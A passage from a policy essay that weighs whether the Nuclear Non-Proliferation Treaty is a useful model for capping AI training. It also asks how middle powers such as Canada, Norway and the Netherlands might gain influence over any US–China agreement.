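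The treaty's defenders also point to the forecasts that preceded it. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, McNamara expected eight more states to have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them never built one, but the treaty probably wasn't what stopped Germany, since the British found no sign of a weapons programme there in 1969.

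Horowitz and Kahn give three reasons why the model does not suit AI:

- AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important use of splitting the atom is a weapon.
- Nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can control. AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones to China and better methods reduce the number needed.
- A country either has the bomb or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

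Their argument about scarce materials is the strongest. They warned in 2025 that cheaper open models might be good enough for most uses, and the OpenRouter figures suggest many customers now think so. Their first argument also explains why an AI cap would meet more resistance than the NPT did. West Germany gave up a weapon it was not building, whereas a cap on training would restrict products that companies already sell.

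Their third argument is less convincing. Bonn's position in the 1960s was also a matter of degree, because its civilian nuclear industry brought it closer to a bomb without giving it one. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that governments negotiated the boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses, since the technology itself did not supply one. Most later proliferation crises grew out of disagreements about where that boundary lay. The limit of 10²⁴ operations would be a negotiated boundary too, and Scher and colleagues admit that their numbers are guesses.

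Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) stressed that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable threat almost from the start. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the bomb could do, and fear of nuclear war helped produce the IAEA and the NPT. The AI accidents of 2026 gave governments something more concrete to fear than they had in 2023, but none was a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

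Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and warnings of failure and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a Finnish briefing paper, takes a similar view and warns that unrestrained competition would hasten the spread of unsafe technology. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets shared standards for a technology that everyone may use. That seems the better model for testing and reporting accidents, but it offers little help to governments that want to stop a particular kind of system from being built.

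Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in limiting further proliferation. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what stability would mean. The superpowers' mutual vulnerability also made Germans doubt American protection, just when Washington was asking them to rely on it permanently. If fear of losing control of AI ever brought Washington and Beijing together, allies might similarly wonder whether they or Beijing mattered more to the Americans.

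### What could middle powers do?

Bonn could not form a common front with the other hesitant states in 1968. Middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, have started to coordinate earlier this time. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes messages between the leaders of Norway, Canada and France. When Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre proposed a common plan, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney answered within ten minutes. Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb published a two-page paper suggesting a global supervisory system, and Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

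These leaders have diplomatic standing, but most of them do not govern the countries with the most leverage over chips. The Netherlands is an important exception, since its government published the 21-country appeal. Japan and South Korea have signed the American supply-chain pact, which may make it harder for them to use their factories as a bargaining tool against Washington. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help bring such countries together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve some choice.

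Other proposals concern what each country should build. Chatham House has also recommended specialising in one part of the AI supply chain until others cannot do without it. Winter-Levy and his colleagues agree that such leverage is valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable when the risks to middle powers are greatest. But it takes a long time to acquire, and they mention that Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Forethought, a research group, suggests building factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, and advises middle powers against building their own leading models because they would struggle to catch up.

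Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think that middle powers can compete and even lead in using AI in their governments and economies. This is a sensible way to become richer, but it would not by itself give an ally more influence over a US–China agreement. It could even reduce that influence, because a country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on American models has more to lose from being cut off. Canada is trying to reduce that risk by building some of its own capacity and forming coalitions on particular issues, as its ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026).

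Bonn's most lasting gain in the 1960s was a seat on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where it could question American plans before a crisis. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow something similar. Its executive council could invite selected states to join its debates and see sensitive information, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with specific leverage over AI might become full members. The Netherlands would have a strong claim to such a seat now, but a weaker one if Chinese companies learn to build machines like ASML's.
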